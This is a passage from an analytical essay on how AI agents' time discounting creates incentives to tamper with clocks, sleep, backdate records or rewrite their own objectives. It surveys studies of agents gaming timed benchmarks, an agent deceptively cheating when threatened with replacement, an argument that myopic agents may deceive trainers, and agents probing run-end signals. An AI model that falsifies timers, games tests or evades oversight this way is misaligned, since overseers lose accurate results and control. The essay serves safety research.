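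What counts as a step depends on the software around the agent. If an agent takes one step each time its language model runs, a script the model writes can do a lot of work within that step. The agent could also hand a 20-step job to another agent. If the handover takes one step and only the first agent's steps count, the discounted reward is 9 instead of 1.2. A discount that designers chose to make an agent short-sighted would then give it a reason to create other agents.

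With exponential weights, changing the origin doesn't affect how plans rank as long as all the plans share the same origin. An agent that can move its recorded launch date is comparing plans with different origins, and the plan that moves the date by 18 days multiplies every later weight by 6.7. An objective that discounts from the present is safer in this respect because its origin is the moment of choice, and the agent can't act before that. However, the agent can still change later readings.

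### What a slower clock is worth

In the first example, the agent would give up as much as 6.9 in reward to slow the clock tenfold, the difference between 8.1 and 1.2. It would give up as much as 2.3 to run the clock at half speed and 8.8 to stop it. Slowing the clock is worth more to the agent when rewards arrive steadily. A reward of 1 every day for ever is worth 10 at the proper speed and about 95 on the slowed clock, so the agent would give up as much as 85 to slow the clock tenfold.

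Slowing or stopping the clock can't raise the value of a reward of 10 above 10, but setting the clock back can, unless the formula rules out negative delays. Suppose the agent notes the present reading and then sets the clock back by 40 ticks. When the reward arrives 20 days later, the clock will read 20 ticks less than the noted reading, so the reward's weight is 0.9⁻²⁰ and its value is about 82.

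If the objective discounts from the present, this gain disappears once the agent takes the new reading as its starting point. The reward is again 20 ticks ahead and worth 1.2, so another reset looks as attractive as the first. The agent could keep spending resources on resets without being better off by its own later standard, much like the hyperbolic discounter that swapped its tickets back. The gain lasts if the objective instead counts from a launch date.

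All these figures assume that the reward arrives on the same day whatever the clock reads. If a payroll program uses the same clock to decide when to pay, slowing the clock tenfold delays the payment until day 200, when the clock has ticked 20 times. The reward is still worth 1.2, so the agent gains nothing. A wrong clock can also disrupt the agent's work, for instance by making it miss appointments, although an agent with a second clock could avoid this.

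### Penalties and deadlines

A future penalty reverses the incentive. A penalty of 10 due in 20 days counts as −1.2 at the proper speed and −8.1 on the slowed clock, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 6.9 to stop anyone from slowing the clock. It would also accept a loss of up to 1.2 to speed the clock up enough to make the penalty negligible.

Most plans have both good and bad consequences. Suppose a plan brings a reward of 10 on day 20 and a penalty of 20 on day 40:

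| Clock speed | Reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 0.15 | −0.004 | 0.14 |
| Proper | 1.22 | −0.30 | 0.92 |
| Two-thirds | 2.45 | −1.20 | 1.25 |
| One-tenth | 8.10 | −13.12 | −5.02 |
| Stopped until day 20, then ten times the proper speed | 10.00 | −0.00 | 10.00 |

If the agent must choose a single speed for its clock, it does best by running it about a third too slowly. If it can change the speed at any time, it stops the clock until the reward arrives and then speeds it up. This makes the plan look excellent, although it does more harm than good when nothing is discounted. Overseers who punish clock tampering weeks later have the same problem, because the agent can use the altered clock to discount the punishment.

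Deadlines create a stronger incentive to tamper with the clock than exponential discounting does. Suppose an objective gives full weight to rewards up to the 30th daily tick and none to later ones. A reward of 10 on day 31 is worth nothing, but if the clock runs just over 3 per cent slow, the reward counts in full, so the agent would give up almost 10 in other rewards to slow the clock that much. With exponential weights, the same change would be worth only about 0.04. If the agent stops the clock before the 31st tick, all later rewards count in full, although the objective was meant to cover only one month. The agent can also keep a penalty due on day 29 from counting by setting the clock two days ahead.

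*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, cheated when given a time limit it couldn't meet. Under threat of replacement, it had to write a program that sorted up to 10,000 numbers in 0.1 milliseconds, which was impossible. The model chose to hack the evaluation rather than fail, and its private notes show that it knew this was deceptive. The test was contrived and the example cherry-picked, and the limit applied to the program's running time, not to how far ahead the agent cared. Still, it illustrates how a hard cut-off can make cheating the only way to score.

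### When the incentive exists

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward that the agent observes. They test for this using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward.

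An agent has an incentive to tamper with a clock only if its actions can affect the clock, the clock affects the discount weight, and the weight affects the agent's score. For example, the incentive is absent if the clock is in another building and the agent has no means of affecting it, or if the agent can reset the clock but its objective doesn't use the readings.

The test can only rule out an incentive. The payroll clock, for example, lies on such a path, yet slowing it gains nothing because the later payment exactly cancels the lighter discount. An agent also has no reason to tamper if the extra weight isn't worth the effort, or if the penalties it expects outweigh the rewards.

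Everitt and colleagues assume that time comes in discrete steps. They say this should make little difference even if the world's time is continuous, provided the steps are fine enough. Their models therefore contain nothing that the agent could slow down or reset, and applying the test to a clock is an inference from their analysis, which doesn't cover clocks.

The second arrow is often missing in ordinary reinforcement learning. Engineers usually put γ in the training program, which counts the steps itself and multiplies rewards by γ. The trained agent doesn't need to calculate discounts, so it may have no objective that a false reading could improve. Training could still teach it to tamper if tampering happened to raise its score. The incentive to tamper is clearer for an agent that compares plans by their predicted rewards and delays, and takes those delays from future clock readings.

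### Readings and modelled time

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways to tamper with reward. An agent can change the function that calculates the reward, for example by rewriting γ, which a later section discusses. Or it can feed the function false information, such as a false clock reading. In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving.

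They also describe a small grid world in which an agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area. By stepping on certain squares, it can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and then going to look at the goal area. An agent that slows its clock similarly distorts its measure of time.

One solution, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what it observes. An agent that has just taped pictures to its camera still believes the goal area is empty. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent should judge future situations with its present model of the world, because otherwise it could raise its score by changing the model.

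For a clock, there are two corresponding objectives:

- An objective over readings multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each tick by which the clock will advance before the reward arrives.
- An objective over modelled time multiplies it by 0.9 for each day that will pass before then, according to the agent's present model.

With the second objective, the agent gains nothing by slowing the clock. It knows that it has slowed the clock and still expects to wait 20 days, so the reward is still worth 1.2. It also has a reason to keep the clock accurate, because it needs to know the time to plan well.

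This solution works only if whoever writes the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs, and if the agent's observations sometimes provide evidence about whether those beliefs are true. An agent that never gets reliable evidence of the date can't have a useful belief about it. Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent that plans around changes to its own model may want to prevent them, so that its later selves keep pursuing the same objective. Such an agent might resist an engineer who tried to correct its estimate of how long its steps take. An agent that plans as though its current model will always guide its choices has no incentive to prevent changes to that model.

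Even under ideal conditions, modelled time doesn't remove the motive to pause. Suppose the agent takes one step a day, the clock keeps running while it sleeps, and the reward of 10 arrives on day 20 whether or not the agent is awake. The table gives the value of that reward:

| What the objective counts | No tampering | Slowing the clock tenfold | Sleeping for 18 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock readings | 1.2 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
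| Agent steps, as the agent models them | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8.1 |
| Calendar days, as the agent models them | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

In the middle row, the agent's model correctly predicts that the agent will take only two steps before the reward arrives, and the objective discounts the reward by two steps. Nobody has been deceived, so basing the objective on accurate beliefs can't correct the result. Everitt and colleagues would probably call this gaming rather than tampering, since they reserve "tampering" for improper influence on the reward process itself. Their models can't represent this case because the agent takes exactly one action at every step and can't skip any.

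An agent that can easily sleep has much more reason to make long plans. If the company's AI agent from the opening example measures time by counting its own steps, the discount discourages a year of preparation only if the agent has to be awake for most of it. If it can set up scripts, sleep for months and wake up to use the results, the months asleep add nothing to the discount.

If the objective discounts by modelled calendar days, the agent gains nothing by slowing the clock or sleeping. It can still look for ways to bring the reward forward and, in theory, to reach an earlier date itself.

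### Reaching the past

A fixed-date objective with exponential weights gives past dates more weight than future ones. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* that this would eventually make an agent obsessed with time travel. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that travel into the past is possible, and discounts by 10 per cent a year from its launch. Armstrong puts the weight of a reward after 70 years at "roughly 0.1%". With a factor of 0.9 a year, it is nearer 0.06 per cent, and it falls below 0.1 per cent after about 66 years. From then on, a 0.1 per cent chance of earning a reward at the launch date is worth more than earning the same reward today for certain, so the agent spends its time searching for a way to travel back.

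Fixed-date objectives are consistent over time, so at launch the agent already wants its later self to look for a time machine in year 100, because almost nothing else that self could do would count for much. If the weights also kept rising for dates before the launch, the agent would start searching immediately, hoping to get back to the big bang.

With a steeper discount, the agent starts the search sooner. Armstrong notes that some proposed designs use discount rates of 90 per cent per second or more, so that an agent looks only a short way ahead. At 90 per cent, a reward's weight falls to 0.1 per cent after three seconds. If designers attach such a discount to fixed dates, the agent will soon have little to care about except the past.

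Armstrong's remedy relies on corrigibility, which here means that designers can change an agent's utility function while compensating the agent for any loss, so that it has no reason to resist. At regular intervals, or even continuously, the designers would replace the high weights on past dates. The new weights could be zero, or they could decrease further into the past just as they do into the future. Setting them to zero in effect gives the agent an objective that discounts from the present. With exponential weights, the change wouldn't affect how the agent ranks plans for the future, as the earlier algebra shows.

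Armstrong concedes that the agent could exploit a loophole by creating other agents to research time travel and return to the present with extra resources. Today still has the highest weight of all the dates the agent cares about, so a reward brought back from year 70 would count about 1,600 times as much as it would have in year 70. To limit this, Armstrong suggests capping the utility the agent can get at any one time, with a cap that could be relaxed for later dates.

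Commenters on the post dispute several parts of the argument. One replies that travel into the past would be extremely valuable to almost anyone, with or without a discount, because it would give them more time to use their resources. On this view, people expect a search for a time machine to fail, so they don't search frantically for one, and the question belongs to physics and research planning, not decision theory. The commenter also points out that the relevant probability is how much another hour of research would improve the agent's chance of achieving time travel, not the chance that time travel is possible. This is a good objection to the 70-year figure, because that improvement is likely to be far smaller than 0.1 per cent.

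Another commenter considers even a probability of 0.1 per cent too high by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Armstrong replies that exponential discounting would eventually make up the difference, and guesses that 100 orders of magnitude might take another 10,000 years. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, that would take only about 2,200 years. A low probability therefore delays the problem but doesn't remove it, unless the probability is exactly zero or the agent treats very small probabilities as zero. Armstrong would prefer agents not to discount, and to get similar effects from facts such as expected growth in wealth, but accepts that some designs, including AIXI, may need a discount for practical reasons.

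An embedded agent may not need a time machine to make a reward count as earlier, although this is a further inference. If its objective takes each reward's date from a log, the agent can enter today's reward under an earlier date. After 70 years, backdating a reward to the launch date would multiply its weight by about 1,600. Like a false clock reading, a false entry would appeal only to an agent whose objective relies on records rather than on the agent's own model of when things happened.

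### Timers in tests of AI agents

AI agents have tampered with timers in tests of how fast their programs run. The measured time in these tests was the score, not a discount on later reward, so an agent could gain from a false time even if it did not care about the future. These cases are evidence that agents can find ways to falsify the time and will use them when a timer determines the result.

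*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A computer normally sends work to such a chip and carries on without waiting, so a fair timer has to wait until the chip has finished. o3's program switched off this wait. It also found the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated and returned that instead of computing its own, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

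METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of its runs on one set of tasks, though not always in ways that involved timers. On a second set, where the model could see all the scoring code, cheating was more than 43 times as common. The people who tried METR's tasks also cheated occasionally, by starting their clocks late.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) includes examples of both false readings and changes to the timed interval. It tested agents on 235 problems that involved speeding up programs for graphics chips. In 134 submissions (3.3 per cent), the program replaced timing functions so that they reported falsely short times. Another 100 (2.5 per cent) put work in a queue that the timer didn't cover, and a further 67 calculated the answer during the correctness check and reused it during the timed run. In all, the benchmark's checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5 per cent). The largest group, 259,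 used less precise arithmetic than the task required, which did not involve tampering with the timing.

An agent can reduce its measured time without access to the clock by moving work outside the timed interval. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a task in which the model had to speed up the training of a language model. The model noticed that the test called one function outside the timed part, moved all the relevant computation into that function, and left the timed part with only a stored result to look up. Anthropic hadn't seen this method in its earlier evaluations and excluded the affected runs from the final scores.

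Agents have also rewritten the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication program four times as fast. The agent cut the number of timed repetitions from ten to two and added 50 milliseconds to the original program's time, so that any new version would look fast by comparison. The measured speedup was 5.1 times, but most of it came from the agent's changes to the test.

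An agent can get a misleading time from a clock without tampering with it. In another case that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview had finished improving a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. The program typically took 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. An agent with several clocks could similarly distort its discount by relying on whichever had run slowest.

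These agents may have learned during training to cheat. METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores on the tests, and suggests that it had learned to cheat for reward in similar training environments. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some support for this. It compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and finds that the training raised the rate of cheating by 32 to 170 per cent. None of its tests involved a timer. Newer models don't necessarily cheat less. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, although METR doesn't say in its summary how much of this involved timers.

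Agents seem to have less success when the timer is out of their reach. In *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026), a separate program times every submission on inputs that the agent hasn't seen. The benchmark's checks sent only 54 of 10,633 submissions to a person for inspection. One agent tried to work out the hidden inputs from the reported speed, by submitting programs that paused for longer or shorter depending on those inputs. This didn't help, because the final test used different inputs.

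*Omokage* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also hid the evaluation code when it tested 28 recent models. The models had no way to change the measured time, and the two kinds of reward hacking recorded in an early round took advantage of unusually easy test inputs instead. On one problem, for instance, every distance the program had to calculate was zero.

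## When the agent does not know what time it is

In an earlier example, an agent thought today was equally likely to be day 0 or day 10. It was offered a bet that won 1 if it was day 0 and lost 2 if it was day 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the agent refused the bet if it discounted from the present (the moving-present agent) and accepted if it discounted from day 0 (the fixed-date agent). Suppose its uncertainty comes from a fair coin. An operator starts the agent once, on day 0 after heads or on day 10 after tails, and the agent can't see the coin or a calendar. If the bet is settled at once, it is worth −0.5 to the moving-present agent and about +0.15 to the fixed-date agent.

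The two agents have the same beliefs and would agree if they knew the date. But the fixed-date agent bets exactly like a moving-present agent that believes there is a 74 per cent chance that today is day 0. More generally, if an agent gives probability p(s) to today being day s, a fixed-date objective weights outcomes in that case by p(s)γˢ. So fixed-date discounting makes an agent act as if early dates were more likely than it believes. This is an inference from the algebra, not an established result.

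The effect grows quickly with the gap between the dates. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that today is day 50 and gives the remaining 1 per cent to day 0. With fixed dates and the same discount factor, it bets as if there were a 66 per cent chance that today is day 0. An overseer who saw only its bets couldn't tell whether the agent was badly wrong about the date or was discounting from its launch.

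Both agents in the original bet want an accurate clock for the ordinary reason that knowing the date would help them choose. The moving-present agent would give up as much as 0.5 to learn the date before choosing, and the fixed-date agent as much as about 0.52.

### Spohn's argument from uncertainty

Spohn gives a general rule for valuing an outcome on a certain date when one doesn't know how far away that date is. Let u(τ) be the utility of getting something τ days from now, and let p(τ) be the probability that date t is τ days from now. The utility of getting it on date t is then

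v(t) = Σ p(τ) · u(τ)

For example, suppose $100 has a utility of 10 if it arrives in seven days and 11 if it arrives in six. Someone who thinks 8 November is equally likely to be six or seven days away should give $100 on 8 November a utility of 10.5.

Spohn derives the rule from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an outcome's utility is the average utility of the ways it could come about, weighted by their probabilities. The derivation also assumes that learning the date has no value in itself, and that knowing what will happen on date t gives no clue about today's date. The second assumption is reasonable for most purchases, but it could fail for an artificial agent. If an operator schedules payments for day 20 only for agents launched on day 10, an agent that learns of such a payment also learns when it was launched.

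Spohn uses the rule to argue that rational agents discount exponentially. Suppose date t is τ days away with probability x, and τ + 1 days away with probability 1 − x. Then

v(t) = x · u(τ) + (1 − x) · u(τ + 1)

v(t + 1) = x · u(τ + 1) + (1 − x) · u(τ + 2)

If the agent knew that t was τ days away, one more day of delay would multiply the utility by r₁ = u(τ + 1)/u(τ). If it knew that t was τ + 1 days away, the ratio would be r₂ = u(τ + 2)/u(τ + 1). Spohn assumes that when the agent doesn't know which is true, v(t + 1)/v(t) must still be either r₁ or r₂, because the agent knows that one of them is correct and its uncertainty is no reason for the discount to change. But the two formulas make v(t + 1)/v(t) a weighted average of r₁ and r₂, which lies strictly between them if they differ, so the assumption can hold only if r₁ = r₂. If this is true for every delay, each extra day reduces utility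 by the same proportion, which is exponential discounting.

The hyperbolic weights from the earlier example, with κ = 0.2 per day, show what the assumption rules out. Suppose the agent is unsure whether date t is today or tomorrow. The table gives the ratio between the values of a reward on date t + 1 and the same reward on date t:

| Probability that t is today | Hyperbolic agent | Exponential agent, γ = 0.9 |
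|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.835 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.844 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.854 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0.857 | 0.9 |

In the three middle rows, the hyperbolic agent violates Spohn's assumption, but it is hard to see what mistake it is making, since it follows Spohn's own averaging rule. The agent knows that the reward on date t is worth either u(τ) or u(τ + 1), and Spohn tells it to use the average, even though the average may equal neither value, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5. Spohn treats the ratio differently on the grounds that basic utilities and their discounting don't depend on beliefs. But this ratio isn't basic, because it is calculated partly from beliefs about the date.

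Spohn grants that the assumption doesn't follow from the averaging rule, but denies that it begs the question. He is unsure how much the argument adds to older ones, since people seldom make economic plans without knowing the date. But he suggests that imagining such a case may be enough. The argument does at least avoid relying on stationarity, which has little normative appeal of its own according to Callender's *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023).

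The calculation is useful to a designer even if it doesn't settle what is rational. An exponential agent's trade-off between two future dates is the same whatever it believes about today's date, so nobody can change that trade-off by giving it a false date. A false date can change a hyperbolic agent's trade-off. In the earlier choice between $100 on day 30 and $110 on day 31, it takes the larger sum if it believes today is day 20 and the smaller one if it believes today is day 29, so someone who controlled its calendar could control which sum it takes. Exponential weights don't help with the coin-toss bet, however, because the payoff there depends on today's date.

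### Several moments that look alike

In the coin-toss bet, the agent runs only once, so the coin gives it a probability for each date. Philosophers disagree about the right probabilities when an agent lives through several moments it cannot tell apart. In the standard example, the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The question is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes.

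Some say a half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. Others say a third, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Adam Elga defended a third in 2000 and David Lewis a half in 2001. Spohn describes the wider debate about such probabilities as still open.

An agent restored from a backup can be in Sleeping Beauty's position. Suppose the operator always runs the agent on day 0 and, if a fair coin lands tails, restores the same backup on day 10. The probability that today is day 10 is a quarter on Lewis's answer and a third on Elga's. Suppose the agent is then offered a bet that gives a reward of 1 if today is day 0 and −2.5 if today is day 10. For an agent that cares only about its present reward, the bet's expected reward is about +0.13 with Lewis's probabilities and −0.17 with Elga's. Two agents with the same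 objective and evidence could therefore choose differently.

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that such probabilities fit into standard decision theory. That theory values each possible outcome separately and then averages the values. This makes sense for possible worlds, because only one of them is real and what happens in the others can't affect it. But two moments or two copies of an agent can exist in the same world, where what happens to one can change the value of what happens to the other.

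In Dai's example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to be protected, so you press C. The theory has trouble explaining this choice because the utility of receiving vaccine A depends on what the other person receives. If you instead evaluate what happens to both people, the result of pressing C is the same whichever one you are, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect your choice. Dai concludes that such probabilities need a new meaning within a broader decision theory, and that until they have one, it isn't clear what disputes over them are about.

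A further inference is that the problem is worse for discounting when the present moves. If the objective discounts from a fixed date, an agent that chose one policy in advance for both of its runs would need only the odds of the coin. An objective that discounts from a moving present has to be defined over Lewis's centred worlds, which specify an individual and a time within a world, so an agent that doesn't know its own position needs some way to weigh the positions it might be in.

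### The button and step 1,000

Uncertainty about time can also make a short-sighted agent behave as if it cared about the future. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger consider an agent that cares only about its reward in the current step. It can press a button that gives it a reward of 1 now but imposes a penalty of 10 on every agent in steps after 1,000. If it knows it is at step 20, it presses the button, because it doesn't care about the later steps where the penalty falls.

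An agent that doesn't know the current step might already be past step 1,000, in which case the penalty would apply to it. If it gives this a probability of p, pressing has an expected value of 1 − 10p and refraining has a value of 0, so it refrains when p is above 10 per cent. It protects later agents because it may be one of them, even though it is no more patient than before.

Xu and Hubinger want agents that press. They compare refraining, which gives up reward now to avoid a later penalty, to an AI system behaving well in training so that it can pursue other goals once deployed. A system that gave no weight to the future would seem to have no reason to do this unless it couldn't tell whether it was in training or already deployed. In that case, deceiving its trainers may have a higher expected value even if only immediate reward counts.

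A similar effect occurs when agents are unsure whose actions are whose. Suppose two players each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 2 and the victim gets −1. Normally, betraying is never worse than cooperating and is sometimes better. Xu and Hubinger add a 50 per cent chance that the players' actions are swapped, which makes cooperating better whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 1 and betraying yields 0.5 on average. Against a betrayer, cooperating yields 0.5 on average and betraying yields −1.

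One remedy they suggest is to build agents that never reason about such uncertainty and always think they know who they are. A commenter replies that this isn't enough, because an agent can be sure that it is in a simulation. The designers would need it to hold a specific belief about its situation, and the commenter doubts that anyone can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. (Trades between an agent's steps, which could have a similar effect even if it knew the time, belong with the later discussion of myopic objectives.)

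An accurate step counter is a more obvious remedy for the button, although the essay doesn't propose one. The agent would have to trust it. If the counter shows step 20 but the agent thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that someone has reset it and the true step is past 1,000, the agent still refrains from pressing the button. A designer who wants the agent to stay short-sighted therefore needs a time signal that the agent has good reason to believe, such as the authenticated signals discussed in a later section.

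### Which year a language model takes it to be

Uncertainty about the time is already a practical problem for language models. A model learns from text written before a certain date, its training cutoff, and people may use it for years afterwards. The cutoff can also be hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that a release date sets a firm upper limit on the cutoff for models that anyone can download, but is less reliable for models available only through a company's servers.

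Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared two ways of finding out which year a model takes to be the present. One is to ask it directly, and the other is to have it continue a phrase such as "In 1960 there" and see which tense it uses. The year implied by the model's grammar is the first for which "is", "are" or "will" becomes more likely than "was" or "were". Across 13 models that had received only their initial training, this year was on average within ten months of the training cutoff.

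A model can state one year but use grammar that implies another. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a small model, in the instructions before each question, that the current year was some year between 1900 and 2250. When asked the year, the model gave the one in its instructions for 94.6 per cent of the 351 years they tried. Its grammar matched the instructions for only 1.7 per cent, and always implied a year between 2019 and 2030. When the instructions put the year at 2223, for example, the model said that it was 2223 but used verbs as if it were 2023. Larger models had the same problem to varying degrees. The best of them always stated the right year, but its grammar matched in only 53 per cent of cases.

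Editing the model's weights produced the opposite mismatch. After an edit meant to shift its present to 2041, its grammar implied 2041, but it still gave the year as 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the two notions of the present rely on different internal mechanisms, and no method they tried shifted both at once.

These experiments test what a model says, not what goals it has. But if a model had an objective that stopped counting rewards after 2030, it would matter which of these years the objective used. An operator could write the date into the instructions and see the model repeat it, but still not know whether the model used that date for everything that depends on it.

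### Knowing the date without acting on it

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), Su, Wang and colleagues tested whether models act on a date they know. In one test conversation, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, then comes back on 5 June and asks how to spend the evening. The conversation still contains the old notes about fasting and resting before the check-up. A sensible answer would treat the appointment as past, without assuming that the user attended it.

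Su and colleagues examined 346 responses from four models that had the current date and showed their reasoning. In 342 of them, the reasoning stated that the appointment had passed, yet 116 of these then treated it as upcoming. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, produced 111 of the 116, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. A longer absence didn't make the mistake rarer. When the experimenters supplied a clock reading, the models treated the appointment as upcoming in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of 93 after 120.

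The error disappeared when the experimenters explicitly stated that the appointment's date had passed. In matched comparisons, responses that treated the appointment as upcoming fell from 73 to 0 out of 123. Perry's professor gets up once he believes that the meeting is starting now, but these models stated the equivalent thought and often carried on as before. So an agent's choices may not reflect the correct date even if its reasoning contains it, and checking the reasoning alone wouldn't reveal which date its objective effectively uses.

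### Elapsed time

Models also have trouble allowing for the time between messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which a user asks about something the model has already looked up, such as a share price, and the model has to decide whether to look it up again. On a scale where random guessing scores 50 per cent, the best model agreed with human judgements only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time without timestamps, and none got above 65 per cent with them.

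The models looked things up more often in conversations with more turns. Cheng and colleagues suggest the models may use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old information is. If so, a month without messages would count as almost no time, much as it does in an objective that counts agent steps. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little effect, but training some smaller models on examples of human preferences improved them greatly.

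AI agents also handle turn limits better than time limits when they negotiate. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, agents running GPT-5.1 reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations. With a limit of four to six minutes, they reached a deal in 4 per cent when the limit was stated only at the start, and in 32 per cent when they saw the remaining time at every turn.

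A repeated message that the deadline was approaching, with no numbers in it, helped even more than a countdown, so the agents had trouble acting on time pressure as well as measuring time. Telling them to keep track of the time themselves raised GPT-5.1's success rate from about 2 to 36 per cent but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's.

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) points out that a model can receive the current time in its instructions but can't observe its own speed or the time that passes while it writes. When asked in advance how long tasks would take them, GPT-5 typically gave estimates about six times too long and GPT-4o nearly four times too long. After finishing tasks that took about 8 seconds, GPT-4o said they had taken 42 seconds.

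Newer agents can do much better when they have access to a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on 222 tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time but could not see or change the timer that recorded the result.

| Model | Runs within 5 per cent of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when asked to work 16 times longer |
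|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.9 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.8 | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.2 | 12.1 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. Astra kept time well, but in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, it appeared to finish and then put itself to sleep until the time was up.

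The agents still relied largely on external cues to track time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed time cues and asked how long a finished run had taken, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. Agents may also look for such cues. The paper cites a public investigation into agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external "heartbeat" signal to probe when their runs would end. That information would be valuable to an agent that cares only about its current run, but the report doesn't establish what those agents wanted.

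A model that makes better use of clocks could be easier to mislead with a false reading. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* tested whether models could tell which of two responses had taken longer to write. With no other cues, they mostly relied on length and were right 67 to 92 per cent of the time. The paper then added each response's length in tokens and timestamps that gave the longer response the shorter time. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, went by the timestamps in 99 per cent of cases, while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B did so in 13 per cent. Going by the timestamps was correct here, because a fast machine can produce a long text quickly. But a model that relies on timestamps this heavily would be easy to mislead with forged ones, unless it had another way to check the time.

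## Whether a preference about the present survives self-modification

So far, the agent's discounting rule has stayed the same, even when its clock or its beliefs about the date were wrong. An agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor could also change the rule. It might replace a preference about "now" with a preference about a date, and the resulting agent would have an objective its designers had not chosen.

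### Turning the present into a date

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, describe an agent that discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It values the two options as follows:

| Day of judgement | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
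|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

If the agent does nothing on Monday, it will take the 16 on Tuesday, which is worth 8 to it on Monday. If it could make its Tuesday self wait, the outcome would be worth 10 to it on Monday, so it would give up as much as 2 that day to control Tuesday's choice.

Miller and Yampolskiy give the rewrite that achieves this. The agent replaces 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday m is 1, so a reward that day has a weight of 1/2 and a reward on Wednesday a weight of 1/3. The two options are again worth 8 and 10, so the agent waits for the 30.

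Because t counts forward from the present and m counts back to the rewrite, t + m is the number of days between the rewrite and the reward. The formula no longer depends on the present, and the agent has a fixed-date objective whose origin is the Monday when it rewrote itself. The same change works for other moving-present weights. A successor that ranks plans by today's weights will pick the plan that today's agent likes best. If the rewrite is free and has no side effects, it can't leave today's agent worse off, and the agent gains whenever its successor would otherwise have chosen differently.

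The rewrite also makes the agent more patient over time, although Miller and Yampolskiy don't mention this. Under the original formula, a reward tomorrow always has half the weight of a reward today. After the rewrite, the steep part of the curve stays fixed at that Monday, so by day 99, one more day of delay reduces a reward's weight by only 1 per cent. A designer who wanted a permanently short-sighted agent would get one that cared more about the future every day. The agent also needs a record of when it made the rewrite, which someone could also alter.

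### When an exponential discounter would do the same

An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 per day values the two options at 14.4 and 24.3 on Monday, and at 16 and 27 on Tuesday. Each Tuesday value is the Monday value divided by 0.9, so the agent waits for the 30 without any rewrite. Fixing its weights to dates would change none of its choices, so it wouldn't give up even a little reward to do so.

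This result holds only under the conditions set out earlier: a known date, an unchangeable past and a single moment of choice. The following examples are inferences from the same algebra.

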